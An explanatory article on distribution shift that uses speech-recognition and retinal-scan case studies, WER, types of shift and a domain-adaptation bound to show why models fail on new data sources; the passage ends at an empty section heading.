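# Why models trained on large datasets fail on new data sources, from speech recognition to medical scanners

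## Two examples and the terms they need

Machine-learning models often do much worse on data from a new source than they did in their developers' tests. The new source may be a different microphone, another make of scanner or a nearby hospital. Researchers use the term distribution shift for the underlying difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. A larger training set does not by itself solve the problem, and the most common way of testing a model cannot detect it.

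Andrew Ng gave an example in his 2016 talk *Nuts and Bolts of Applying Deep Learning*. At the time, he led the AI team at Baidu, the Chinese search company, which had a good speech recogniser and wanted to build it into a rear-view mirror so that drivers could ask for directions aloud. Baidu already had speech data from "all sorts of places", some bought and some from users who had given permission, but none from the mirror. "Let's call it 50,000 hours", Ng said. With a good deal of work, product managers could record perhaps 10 more hours in cars with the mirror installed. The team had to decide how to use each set of recordings, and whether to discard the 50,000 hours.

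Both numbers are round figures for illustration, and Ng reported no error rates for the mirror. He advised keeping the 50,000 hours and reserved the 10 hours for measuring the result. Teams used to build a separate model for each product, but a large enough neural network can train on all the data at once, which usually helps somewhat and rarely hurts. But he said it is "a little bit luck" whether a model carries over to a very different test set.

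The second example comes from an eye hospital. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that reads three-dimensional scans of the retina and recommends how urgently a patient needs a specialist. The system got 5.5% of referrals wrong on scans from the type of machine that had produced its training data, and 46.6% wrong on scans from another manufacturer's machine used at the same hospital.

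Ng has since described similar failures in medicine. Stanford HAI's *Health Care's AI Future* quotes him as including his own recent models among those that perform worse at a new hospital. He said in Radiology Business' *Artificial intelligence may not upend radiology until 2030s* that a technician there setting up the imaging a little differently is enough to cause this. A human radiologist who changes hospitals copes easily with such differences.

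### Learning from examples

Both systems learned from labelled examples, each of which pairs an input with the right answer. For the recogniser, that means an audio clip and its transcript, and for the eye system, a scan and the correct referral. The model is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values. A training program feeds in an input, compares the output with the label, adjusts the values slightly to bring the output closer to the label, and repeats this over the whole collection. Nothing in this procedure separates the properties of speech from those of the microphones that recorded it, so the model also learns any quirk of the equipment that helps lower the error.

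A data source is the device, site, application or group of users that data come from. A domain is a group of data with shared characteristics, such as voice-search queries or scans from one make of scanner. The training distribution is the mix of cases the training data came from, with its particular proportions of dictation and phone calls and its range of accents. The deployment distribution is the mix the model receives in use. Any difference between the two distributions is called distribution shift.

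A model with enough adjustable values can memorise its examples, so a low error on the training data is little evidence that it will work on others. Developers therefore hold some examples back and measure the error on those. Examples held back at random are a fair sample of the pool, so the usual margin of error for random samples applies. De Fauw and colleagues' first test had 997 patients and an error rate of 5.5%, which gives a margin of about 1.4 percentage points either way. The error rate on the other scanner was roughly forty points above the top of that range.

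The first test was sound, and it measured the error on scans from the first type of machine rather precisely. Testing ten times as many patients would have narrowed the margin of error to less than half a point, but it would still have given no information about the error on scans from the second machine.

### Word error rate

Speech researchers score a recogniser by comparing its output with a human transcript. They line up the two strings of words so as to need the fewest corrections, and then count the words substituted ($S$), deleted ($D$) and inserted ($I$). The word error rate, or WER, divides that count by the number of words $N$ in the correct transcript:

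$$\text{WER} = 100 \times \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose a driver says "find the nearest petrol station" and the recogniser prints "find nearest metro station now". It dropped "the", put "metro" for "petrol" and added "now". Three errors over five spoken words give a WER of 60%. Because insertions count, the rate can exceed 100%. If someone says "stop" and the output is "it is on top", the WER is 400%.

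The missing "the" costs this driver nothing, while "metro" sends the car to the wrong place, and WER counts them alike. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, report general agreement that a measure with weights for important words would be better, and no agreement on one that suits every application. Their textbook also lists rough error rates for the best systems of about 2023–24 on different kinds of American English:

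| Kind of speech | WER |
|---|---|
| Audiobooks, cleaner recordings | 1.4% |
| Telephone calls between strangers | 5.8% |
| Telephone calls between family members | 11% |
| Interviews with speakers of African American English | 16.2% |
| Dinner parties, distant microphones | 25.5% |

These figures may come from different systems, so we can't use them to measure how much worse any single model performs from one row to the next. They do show that a WER means very little unless the reader knows what kind of speech it was measured on.

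### Three kinds of shift

The input is $X$ and the correct outcome is $Y$. A distribution over cases has two parts. $P(X)$ is how often each input occurs, and $P(Y|X)$ is how the outcome depends on the input. The subscript $S$ marks the source, where the training data comes from, and $T$ marks the target, where the model is used.

In covariate shift the inputs change and the right answer for any given input does not:

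$$P_S(X) \neq P_T(X), \qquad P_S(Y|X) = P_T(Y|X)$$

A microphone in a car picks up engine hum and wind, but the correct transcript of "turn left" is still "turn left". A different scanner changes the texture and contrast in a picture of the same retina, but a specialist would still read the same disease from it. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists scanners, imaging protocols and patient populations as the common causes of such changes in medicine. The second equation describes the correct answers and doesn't guarantee that the model will give them, because the model may have learned nothing reliable about the region where the new inputs lie.

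In label shift, the frequency of outcomes, $P(Y)$, changes, but how each outcome looks or sounds, $P(X|Y)$, stays the same. For example, drivers say street names far more often than people dictating letters do, though each name sounds the same in both settings. A speech recogniser trained mostly on dictation will tend to mistake a driver's rare street name for a common word.

Suppose the scanner's model flags 90% of diseased eyes and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. In a referral clinic where a quarter of the eyes are diseased, 75% of its flags are correct. In a screening programme where 2% are diseased, only about 16% of the flags from the same model and machine are correct. The proportion of diseased eyes has changed, but the appearance of each group in the images has not. This kind of shift is often the easiest to correct. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard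 for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes corrections that need only unlabelled data from the new setting and a table of how often the model mistakes each outcome for another, although these methods rely on assumptions of their own.

Concept shift is a change in $P(Y|X)$, the relation between input and outcome, and it can happen even when the inputs stay the same. One customer wants every "um" in the transcript and another wants them left out, so the same clip has two correct transcripts. A hospital revises its referral rules, and a scan that was once labelled "routine" is now labelled "urgent". *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives revised treatment protocols as its example, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes new knowledge that moves the boundary between labels. Training on more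 data labelled under the old rule only makes the model fit that rule more closely.

Real cases can fit more than one category, as the scanner does. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* puts different imaging equipment in a fourth category, in which disease rates stay fixed but the appearance of each disease changes. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* puts it under covariate shift. Both descriptions can be true of the same machine, as long as its images still contain what a specialist needs. If the new machine blurs a detail that used to distinguish two diseases, the same image could show either one. $P(Y|X)$ has then changed too, so the case is no longer a pure covariate shift.

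If the old machine could never have produced a picture like the new one's, then $P_S(Y|X)$ is undefined at that picture, so the two domains can't be compared there. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) offers a definition that pairs inputs from the two domains by optimal transport (roughly, the way of moving one distribution onto the other with the least total movement) and compares the outcomes within each pair.

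Shifts also occur together. Speech recorded at the rear-view mirror contains engine noise and street names, and its transcripts may follow their own rules for writing house numbers. Correcting for one of these differences can leave the others in place.

### What more data buy

In the same talk, Ng named scale as the biggest trend in deep learning. Large networks keep improving as their training data grow, while older methods level off. Even so, 50,000 hours of training data might not overcome a problem like engine noise, and learning theory explains fairly precisely why.

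Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied a model that chooses between two answers, such as "urgent" and "not urgent". Let $h$ be the model, $\mathcal{H}$ the class of models from which training selects it, $\epsilon_S(h)$ its error on the training distribution $D_S$ and $\epsilon_T(h)$ its error on the deployment distribution $D_T$. Then

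$$\epsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$$

The deployment error is at most the error on the training distribution, plus half a measure of the distance between the training and deployment distributions, plus the error of the best single model for both.

The distance measures how differently two models in the class can disagree on training and deployment data. Each pair of models has one disagreement rate on cases from the training distribution and another on cases from deployment. Half the distance is the largest gap between these two rates for any pair. If the pair with the largest gap disagrees on 2% of scans from the old machine and 32% of scans from the new one, half the distance is 0.30. This definition is useful because two models can give nearly the same answers on all the data the developers have and still disagree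 often on scans from the new machine, so the training data give little reason to prefer the one that will work there.

The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of error on the training distribution and error in deployment that any model in the class can achieve. If no model in the class does well on both, $\lambda$ is large, and training on the old data does not guarantee low error on the new data.

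The proof is short. Let $h^*$ be the model that achieves $\lambda$.

1. On deployment cases, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. So $\epsilon_T(h)$ is at most the error of $h^*$ plus the rate of disagreement.
2. The rate of disagreement in deployment exceeds the rate on the training distribution by at most half the distance, because the distance comes from the worst pair.
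3. On the training distribution, $h$ and $h^*$ can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement is at most $\epsilon_S(h) + \epsilon_S(h^*)$.

Adding these up gives the bound.

Adding more data from the same pool brings the error that the developers measure closer to the true $\epsilon_S(h)$, and may help training find a model with a lower true error. Neither the distance nor $\lambda$ depends on the size of the training set. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a related bound in which the training sample size $n$ appears in only one term, the error from learning from a limited sample, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. A hundredfold increase in data, say from 500 hours to 50,000, divides that term by ten but does not affect the terms for the change in inputs and the change in labelling.

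A larger model does not necessarily solve the problem either. A wider class $\mathcal{H}$ can lower $\lambda$, but it also contains more pairs of models that might disagree, so the distance stays the same or grows.

This argument depends on the extra data coming from the same pool. Fifty thousand hours from many sources differ from fifty thousand hours of audiobooks because adding a new source changes the training distribution and may bring it closer to speech in the car. Ben-David and colleagues also analysed training on a weighted mix of plentiful old data and scarce new data. With the best weights, their bound is never looser than the one for the new data alone. This gives some theoretical support to Ng's advice to keep the 50,000 hours, at least for two-way classification.

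The bound sets a maximum for the deployment error but does not predict it. If the training-distribution error is 5%, half the distance is 0.30 and $\lambda$ is 6%, the deployment error can be at most 41%, so an actual error of either 3% or 40% would be consistent with the bound. Developers can estimate the distance without labels by training a classifier to tell training cases from deployment cases. The better the classifier does, the greater the distance. But if it always succeeds, as it probably would with two makes of scanner whose images look very different, the bound exceeds 100% and rules nothing out. $\lambda$ also depends on the deployment error, which nobody can measure without labelled deployment cases. The theorem covers only choices between two answers, so it does not apply to transcripts. It is most useful for showing which quantities matter and which one a bigger training set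 can affect.

The same blindness can affect a test that does include the new source, if it includes too little of it. Suppose a recogniser has a WER of 5% in quiet rooms and 40% in a moving car, and that 99% of the words in the test set come from quiet rooms. The overall figure is

$$0.99 \times 5\% + 0.01 \times 40\% = 5.35\%$$

For someone driving, it is 40%. Making the test set a hundred times larger in the same proportions would establish the 5.35% more firmly.

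The overall error rate also distorts decisions about what to fix. Halving the drivers' error rate to 20% would lower the overall rate only to 5.15%, while cutting the error rate in quiet rooms by half a percentage point would lower it to below 4.9%. A team that tunes its model to the overall rate will therefore work on quiet rooms and leave the drivers' error rate at 40%.

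## How a speech recogniser trained on 56,000 hours failed on other audio

The closest published measurement to Ng's example comes from Google. In *Recognizing Long-Form Speech Using Streaming End-to-End Models* (2019), Narayanan, Prabhavalkar and colleagues trained a recogniser on 56,000 hours of English voice search, the short queries that people speak into a phone. They tested it on five kinds of audio, none of which came from a car.

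The team had prepared the model for two likely differences by mixing simulated background noise into the training recordings and making versions at two sampling rates, 16 kHz and 8 kHz. The sampling rate is the number of times per second that a device measures the sound wave. A recording can hold frequencies only up to half that rate, so 8 kHz audio, the usual kind on telephone lines, has nothing above 4 kHz. The team did not vary the length of the clips, which averaged 6.2 seconds.

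For the audiobook test, a text-to-speech program with a single voice read passages of at least 200 words from a novel. The other four sets were real recordings. The last three columns of the table split the WER into its three kinds of error.

| Test audio | Average length | WER | Deleted | Inserted | Substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice search | 7.6 s | 4.9% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| Telephone speech in short segments | 4.7 s | 17.5% | 8.6% | 1.6% | 7.4% |
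| Synthesised audiobook | 66 s | 49.0% | 43.6% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Call-centre conversations | 220 s | 58.0% | 52.2% | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| YouTube videos | 319 s | 69.1% | 65.4% | 0.5% | 3.2% |

The recogniser's error rate was ten times as high on audiobooks read by a clean synthetic voice as on queries spoken in the street, though the audiobooks ought to be easier. Deletions made up almost 90% of the errors on audiobooks and about 95% on YouTube.

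On YouTube, the model left out about 65 of every 100 words. It transcribed the other 35 or so and got about three of them wrong, or 9%. Those may have been the easier words, so it might have done worse on the rest. Still, its main fault was omitting words rather than mishearing them.

The paper says little about what the recordings contain. Language Log's *AI is brittle*, a linguist's commentary from the same year, points out that a label such as "YouTube" or "call-center" can cover many topics, formats and recording qualities. The table shows how badly the model did on these collections, but not which property of a YouTube video caused the errors. Finding that out takes experiments that change one property at a time.

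### Why the model left words out

A group that included some of the same researchers looked for the cause a year later. Chiu, Narayanan and colleagues (2020), in *RNN-T Models Fail to Generalize to Out-of-Domain Audio*, studied the type of model used in 2019, a recurrent neural network transducer, or RNN-T. It has three parts:

- The encoder turns the sound into a series of numerical summaries, one for each slice of 60 milliseconds in the 2019 model.
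- The prediction network works on the text produced so far, much like the predictive text on a phone.
- The joint network combines the two and gives a probability to every possible next output.

The next output is either a piece of a word or a special symbol called a blank. A blank adds no text and moves the model on to the next slice of sound. Blanks are a normal part of the output, because a word usually lasts for several slices and pauses contain no words at all. For a recording of $T$ slices and a transcript of $U$ word pieces, every path through the model has exactly $T$ blanks and $U$ pieces. Its probability is a product with one factor for each step:

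$$P(\text{path}) = \prod_{i=1}^{T+U} P(\text{output}_i \mid \text{sound so far},\ \text{text so far})$$

The probability of a transcript is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that produce it. An empty transcript has only one path, $T$ blanks in a row.

The probabilities along a path multiply, so the effect of a small bias towards blanks grows with the length of the recording. Suppose that, wherever a new word piece should start, the model normally gives the right piece a probability of 0.6 and the blank 0.4, but unfamiliar audio swaps the two numbers. Each skipped piece then makes a path 1.5 times as probable, if everything else stays equal. The median voice query has 8 word pieces, so a path that skips all of them is about 26 times as probable as one that outputs them all. For a passage of 40 pieces, the factor is about 11 million.

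The recogniser can't score every possible transcript, so it uses a beam search. At each slice it keeps a small set of the most probable partial transcripts, called the beam, and drops the rest. Chiu and colleagues describe how this goes wrong:

1. On unfamiliar or very long audio, the blank gets too high a probability in places where someone is speaking.
2. An empty partial transcript therefore stays in the beam beside the correct ones.
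3. As the search continues, the empty transcript and its continuations begin to outscore the correct ones and push them out of the beam.
4. The search can't recover a transcript that it has dropped, so a whole passage disappears from the output.

Their worked example comes from a different model, which they had trained on short YouTube clips. This model processes a whole recording before it produces any text. The beam at first held the correct opening, "hey guys i don't know a", but later filled with short stock phrases that had branched off from the empty transcript. One of them contained "subscribe", a word nobody says in the video but which probably occurs very often in the training data.

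Chiu and colleagues also tested the effect of length directly. They took one video with very many deletions and made excerpts of its first 10 seconds, its first 11 seconds and so on up to 29. Each excerpt began with the same five slices without speech, where the blank should have a high probability regardless of the excerpt's length. Early in training, the probability of a blank in those slices was about the same for every excerpt. Late in training, it varied a great deal, particularly for excerpts longer than 15 seconds. The training clips were all shorter than 15.36 seconds. The evidence comes from a single video, but it separates length from the other differences because the speaker, microphone and opening silence were the same each time.

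### How further training raised the error

As training went on, the search model's error on held-out voice queries kept falling, but its error on the audiobook began to rise after about 50,000 steps. To find out which part of the model caused this rise, Chiu and colleagues continued training the version from step 50,000 to step 300,000, letting only some of its parts change.

| Parts updated after step 50,000 | Audiobook WER at step 300,000 |
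|---|---|
| All parts | 45.1% |
| Encoder only | 48.7% |
| Prediction network only | 14.0% |

The damage came from the encoder, the only part that receives sound. Chiu and colleagues call this overfitting to the training domain. In ordinary overfitting, a model memorises its training examples and its error on held-out examples rises. Here the error on held-out search queries fell, so a team relying on the usual check would have carried on training. The same thing happened in the earlier experiment, where one search model had an error rate of 34.5% on YouTube after 50,000 steps and a much higher one at the end of training. Choosing the earlier version requires some labelled audio from outside voice search.

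Regularisation is the general name for methods that make it harder for a model to fit the peculiarities of its training data. The team combined three of them:

- Weight noise adds small random amounts to the model's adjustable values during training.
- SpecAugment distorts the training audio, mainly by blanking out random stretches of time and bands of frequency.
- Random state passing changes how a clip begins. The network carries a running memory from slice to slice, which normally starts empty for each clip. With state passing, half of the clips start with the memory left over from another clip, so short clips imitate one long recording.

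| Training method | Voice search | Audiobook | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.9% | 48.6% | 67.0% |
| Weight noise | 4.7% | 31.3% | 59.8% |
| SpecAugment | 4.6% | 16.5% | 52.9% |
| SpecAugment and state passing | 5.1% | 11.9% | 27.3% |
| All three | 5.1% | 11.9% | 25.3% |

(The YouTube test here consists of 119 videos of 2 to 10 minutes. It isn't the set on which the 2019 model scored 69.1%.)

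The YouTube error fell from 67.0% to 25.3% without any new recordings, so a large part of the failure lay in the training method. The models in the first and last rows are also a real example of the disagreement that Ben-David and colleagues' bound allows for, since their error rates differ by 0.2 points on search queries and by more than 40 on YouTube. A team that could test only on search queries would have picked SpecAugment alone, at 4.6%, and got a model that was wrong on more than half the words in YouTube videos.

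Even with all three methods, the recogniser got one word in four wrong. Training on audio from several domains helped more, reducing the error rate on the 2019 YouTube set to 12.0%.

Changing how the model was run helped more for a recogniser with much less training data. Chiu and colleagues trained one on LibriSpeech, a public collection of audiobook recordings. Its word error rate (WER) was 3.2% on LibriSpeech's test set and 99.8% on YouTube, where it left out almost every word. They then cut the videos into 16-second pieces that overlapped by 2 seconds, ran the same model on each piece and merged the results. This reduced the WER on YouTube to 33.0%.

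Deletions fell from 99.5% to 3.6% in that experiment, but substitutions rose from 0.2% to 22.2%. Most of the remaining errors were words that sound like the right one, which Chiu and colleagues attributed to the training set's limited vocabulary. Nobody could have measured this second problem while the model was deleting almost every word. The same cutting method did not help the streaming search model, probably because such models are poor at marking when each word occurred.

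### The same dictation at two sampling rates

*Toward Domain-Invariant Speech Recognition via Large Scale Training*, an earlier Google study by Narayanan, Misra and colleagues (2018), isolated the effect of sampling rate. The team built older, conventional recognisers, in which one model processes the sound and a separate language model estimates which word sequences are likely. Every recogniser used the same language model, so the differences between them come from the model that processes sound. The team trained three versions, each on a different domain, and tested each version on all three domains.

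| Test audio | Trained on call-centre audio | Trained on voice search and dictation | Trained on YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictation, 16 kHz | 97.8% | 7.7% | 13.9% |
| Dictation, 8 kHz | 24.1% | 8.2% | 13.9% |
| YouTube, 16 kHz | 97.2% | 54.9% | 15.9% |
| Call centre, 8 kHz | 20.5% | 25.4% | 20.4% |
| Telephone conversations, 8 kHz | 27.8% | 31.4% | 24.2% |

The call-centre model got almost every word of the dictation wrong at 16 kHz. When the researchers reduced the same recordings to 8 kHz, which removes the upper half of the frequencies, the model's error rate fell to 24.1%.

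The model's input measured the energy in 128 frequency bands between 125 Hz and 7.5 kHz. All the call-centre training audio was sampled at 8 kHz, so the bands above 4 kHz were practically empty in every example. Dictation sampled at 16 kHz had energy in those bands. A person would probably find the 16 kHz audio clearer, but the model had never been trained on input like it.

The remaining 24.1% is about three times the 8.2% of the model trained on search and dictation. Some of that gap may arise because the call-centre model was trained on only about 1,000 hours. The YouTube model did best overall, but its training data was both the largest (117,000 hours) and the most varied, so we can't tell from the table whether the amount or the variety mattered.

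These results also suggest that the RNN-T design was not the only cause. The conventional recogniser trained on search and dictation had an error rate of 54.9% on YouTube, more than three times that of the model trained on YouTube. However, Narayanan and colleagues argued in 2019 that newer models, which learn the sound and the language together, are affected more than conventional ones by a mismatch between training and test data.

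Researchers outside Google found the same failure in public data. *Toward Cross-Domain Speech Recognition with End-to-End Models* (Nguyen, Stüker and Waibel, 2020) used collections of telephone conversations, lectures, read books and broadcast news. A conventional recogniser trained on read books had a word error rate of 6.5% on read books and 61.6% on telephone calls. One trained on telephone calls had an error rate of 23.3% on calls and 65.7% on lectures. The researchers used a language model suited to each test's domain, so the wording of the lectures can't be the main explanation.

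They also trained a small classifier to tell which collection a very short stretch of sound came from, much like the classifier that estimates the distance in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. It was right 92.6% of the time, and 96.5% with a slightly longer stretch. It identified telephone speech almost perfectly, probably because the upper frequency bands are empty.

### Which causes still matter

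Real recordings usually differ from the training data in several ways at once. Godambe, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible ASR*, tested recognisers on Indian customer-service calls in English. The calls combined an 8 kHz line, spontaneous speech, Indian accents and callers in noisy places. Whisper large-v3, an open model from OpenAI, had a word error rate of 28.7%, and Google's commercial telephone model had 27.2%. Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026), in *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, measured an error rate of 11.9% for Whisper large-v3 on role-played calls with Indian speakers, recorded at 16 kHz and mostly in quiet homes. The two tests differ in too many ways for a proper comparison, but they suggest that accent alone doesn't account for most of the 28.7%.

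Audio compression seems to be a fairly small problem once training includes it. In the 2018 study, the strongest MP3 compression raised the error rate on voice search from 10.5% to 13.6%, and training with simulated compression brought it back to 10.6%. *Factors affecting ASR performance* (2026), a test on Indian languages, found that accuracy over modern wideband phone connections was close to accuracy on clean recordings.

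Unusual channels can still cause trouble. *The Voice on the Line* (2026) describes a voice agent that received phone calls converted from 8 kHz to 16 kHz at some earlier stage, which left a faint, even noise above the speech band. The developers had trained a filter to isolate the caller's voice. Half of its training calls had the narrow band of a telephone line, but none of those had any energy above that band. When the noise was removed before the filter, the recogniser got 170 of the caller's words right instead of 120 with one version of the filter, and 180 instead of 165 with another. The test was small, but the fault closely resembles that of the 2018 call-centre model.

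Noise and distance remain serious problems. In the 2018 study, noise raised the dictation error from 7.7% to 30.6%, and training with simulated noise reduced it to 12.3%. Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026), in *FFASR*, have since tested current models using the same 15 speakers and sentences in every condition. They recorded the speech in a room without echoes, then simulated how it would sound in 14 furnished rooms with different amounts of noise. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the energy of the speech with that of everything else, and at 0 decibels the two are equal.

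| Condition | Average WER of 15 systems | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the microphone | 4.4% | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| Across a room, 14 decibels or more | 10.1% | 6.7% | 15.1% |
| Across a room, 8 to 12 decibels | 20.5% | 13.9% | 29.5% |
| Across a room, −2 to 6 decibels | 41.3% | 28.4% | 57.0% |

When the speaker is close to the microphone, the systems perform almost the same. In the noisiest rooms, even the best system gets more than a quarter of the words wrong. Most of the paper's authors work for Treble Technologies, which makes room-simulation software, so the simulation's realism is worth checking. They checked it in one office, where the average error was 29.0% with measured room acoustics and 27.7% with simulated ones.

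A microphone in the rear-view mirror might pick up worse noise than this. *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved*, a 2017 essay on the limits of recognisers, says the signal-to-noise ratio in a moving car can be as low as −5 decibels, meaning the noise has about three times as much energy as the speech. But a driver sits closer to the microphone than most of the simulated speakers, and a car echoes differently from a living room.

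Some newer models make a different kind of error. The two smallest versions of Whisper have error rates below 10% on clean speech, but 117% and 137% in the noisiest rooms. Saini and colleagues found that these models repeated phrases and invented sentences where there was little or no speech. Invented sentences are harder for a reader to spot than the gaps the 2019 model left in its transcripts.

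Some current systems have largely overcome the problem with long recordings. Beck and colleagues recorded conversations of 5 to 15 minutes. Parakeet v2, a recent transducer model from Nvidia, had a word error rate (WER) of 8.8% on the uncut recordings and 9.2% on short segments cut by hand. So a descendant of the RNN-T can process audio of a length at which the 2019 model failed. Other systems still depend on how the audio is cut. Whisper large-v3's WER rose from 10.7% on the hand-cut segments to 42.9% on fixed 30-second pieces.

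Recognisers built around large language models have brought the problem back. *DirectSpeech2LLM* (2026) describes one trained on clips of up to 20 seconds. Its developers tested two versions on audiobook clips joined into longer recordings. Both had an error of 0.62% at one minute, but at twenty minutes their errors were 33% and 38%, compared with 12% for a simpler model. *FBK's Long-form SpeechLLMs for IWSLT 2026 Instruction Following* (2026) reports that repeated insertions were the main form of invented text in transcripts of long recordings.

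Speech recognisers can also still drop words from long audio. *Aligner-Encoders* (2025) shows a newer design losing the end of an utterance 1.5 times as long as the longest in its training data.

**Speaking style.** The call-centre model's error rate rose from 20.5% on call-centre audio to 27.8% on the 2018 telephone test, which was acoustically similar but more conversational. Whispering is a more extreme change because the vocal cords don't vibrate. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) tested eleven dictation systems. On normal speech in a quiet room, Zoom's system had an error rate of 7.4% and one of OpenAI's had 7.3%. On whispered speech, Zoom's rose to 34.7% and OpenAI's to 8.8%.

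Those figures come from one speaker and only 16 whispered messages. In a second test with 107 speakers, four of the systems, including Zoom's, lost between 7% and 31% of the whispered words, while six others lost less than 2%.

These deletions look like the ones from 2019 but may have another cause. Many products first run a voice activity detector, a small model that decides whether anyone is speaking. When Mansoor and colleagues put one in front of Whisper and let it discard whatever it classed as silence, the error rate on whispered speech rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. Whisper never received the missing audio, so retraining it would not have helped. Outside testers of a commercial service usually can't tell which component lost the words.

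Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of wording by changing only the language model. When the language model didn't match the test material, the word error rate of a recogniser trained on all four collections rose from 6.4% to 10.7% on read books and from 23.2% to 27.5% on telephone calls. Both increases were about four percentage points, far smaller than those caused by the acoustic mismatch. The extra errors may well fall on the words that matter most, such as street names. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026), a test with more than 690 hours of recent speech, found that the overall word error rate often hides much higher error rates on specialist speech full of names and technical terms.

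Beck and colleagues' calls cover fourteen English accents, with 10 to 16 speakers for each. The average error across twelve models ranged from 6.2% for Australian speakers to 14.8% for Singaporean ones. Even the model with the lowest average error, Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, had an error of 4.7% for Australian speakers and 11.1% for Scottish ones.

A new version of a model can also work better for one group and worse for another. Between its second and third large versions, Whisper's error on Indian English fell from 33.0% to 11.9%, while its error on South African English rose from 16.2% to 19.1%. The average over all fourteen accents fell only from 16.0% to 15.0%.

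## How a diagnostic model fails on a different scanner or at another hospital

De Fauw and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and Moorfields Eye Hospital built their eye-scan system as two separate networks. When the system had a 46.6% error rate on a second make of scanner, they could therefore trace the errors to one of the networks. The system read optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans. OCT is similar to ultrasound but measures reflections of near-infrared light instead of sound, and it shows details as small as about 5 micrometres.

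### The eye-scan study

Moorfields sorts new patients into four groups: urgent, semi-urgent, routine and observation only. The system chooses a group in two steps:

1. A segmentation network labels every voxel of the scan (a voxel is the three-dimensional version of a pixel) with one of 15 classes, such as healthy retina, fluid inside the retina or a gap caused by a blink. The result is a tissue map.
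2. A classification network receives only the map. It gives a probability to each of the four referrals and to ten more specific findings.

To train the segmentation network, ophthalmologists outlined the tissues by hand in 877 scans covering a wide range of diseases. They outlined only about three of the 128 slices in each scan, which took about as much work as outlining 21 complete scans. The classification network needed many more examples, so it was trained on 14,884 scans from 7,621 patients, with each scan labelled with the diagnosis and the right referral. The segmentation network automatically turned these scans into tissue maps.

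The team trained five copies of each network, with different random starting values and a different order of examples, and averaged the 25 results.

All the training scans came from a machine made by Topcon. On 997 new patients scanned with the same type of machine, the system made 55 wrong referrals (5.5%), and it never sent an urgent patient to observation only. The two best of eight human experts got 6.7% and 6.8% wrong when they saw only the scans.

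The second test used 116 patients scanned with the Spectralis, a machine from Heidelberg Engineering, and the system got 54 of them (46.6%) wrong. The machine is by far the most likely cause, because the patients attended the same hospital under the same referral rules as in the first test, and the mix of cases was similar, with 29% urgent compared with 25%. The team had picked the Spectralis partly because its images differ so much from Topcon's, so this error rate is closer to a worst case than to a typical one. On a small set of scans from a Zeiss machine, the error rate was 16.4%.

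The tissue maps showed that the fault lay in the segmentation network, which had labelled unfamiliar structures in the Spectralis images as extra layers of retina. The network's five versions also produced very different maps of the same scan.

Ophthalmologists then outlined 527 slices from 152 Spectralis scans. The team retrained the segmentation network on these slices and the 877 old scans, but did not change the classification network.

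| Machine | Cases tested | Error before | New scans for retraining | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topcon | 997 | 5.5% | – | – |
| Heidelberg Spectralis | 116 | 46.6% | 152 | 3.4% |
| Zeiss Cirrus | 61 | 16.4% | 6 | 9.8% |

The 3.4% error rate is four patients out of 116, so the true rate could be from about 1% to 9%. That isn't enough to show that the system works better on the Spectralis than on the Topcon machine. Errors on the Zeiss scans fell from ten to six, which could easily be partly luck.

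Moving to the Spectralis took more than the 152 scans. The team used another 112 labelled Spectralis scans to choose the network's settings and 116 to test the result, for a total of 380. That is still far fewer than 14,884, and none of the new training scans needed a referral label.

De Fauw and colleagues also redesigned the segmentation network for retraining, with separate first layers for each make of machine, and trained it on five Spectralis samples for every two from Topcon. They give no result for retraining on the 152 scans without these changes, so a team that simply continued training the old network might need more scans.

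### Why the tissue map carries over

The classification network receives a map of the shapes and positions of tissues, without the scan's brightness, contrast or noise. A pocket of fluid has the same shape whichever machine recorded it. The team also converted every map to the same grid to remove differences in voxel size.

Let $X$ be the scan, $Z$ the tissue map and $Y$ the correct referral. A change of machine alters $P(X)$ a great deal. If the segmentation network labels the tissues correctly on both machines, though, the same eye gives nearly the same map, so

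$$P_S(Z) \approx P_T(Z), \qquad P_S(Y|Z) \approx P_T(Y|Z)$$

for similar patients. The classification network then works on data much like its training data, and everything it learned about disease from the 14,884 scans still applies. Only the segmentation network has to learn how each tissue looks on the new machine. Those labels are easier to get, because an ophthalmologist can outline fluid on the scan itself, whereas the team took the correct referrals for its test patients from later clinical records.

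The approximation fails if the maps are wrong. The original segmentation network gave the classification network maps full of layers that did not exist. For each new machine, a team therefore has to make the maps independent of the device and check that they are.

The map must also contain everything the decision depends on. Each voxel gets one label, so the map discards texture within a tissue and gradual properties such as inflammation. De Fauw and colleagues say the map might need more detail for other diseases, such as glaucoma and dementia.

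De Fauw and colleagues also trained a single network that predicted the referral directly from the raw scan. Its error rate on the Topcon test was 5.5%, the same as the two-part system's, so a team with only Topcon scans could not have chosen between the two designs on accuracy. The researchers report no Spectralis result for the single network, so we can't tell how much worse it would have done or how many scans it would have needed to recover.

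### What differs between machines and sites

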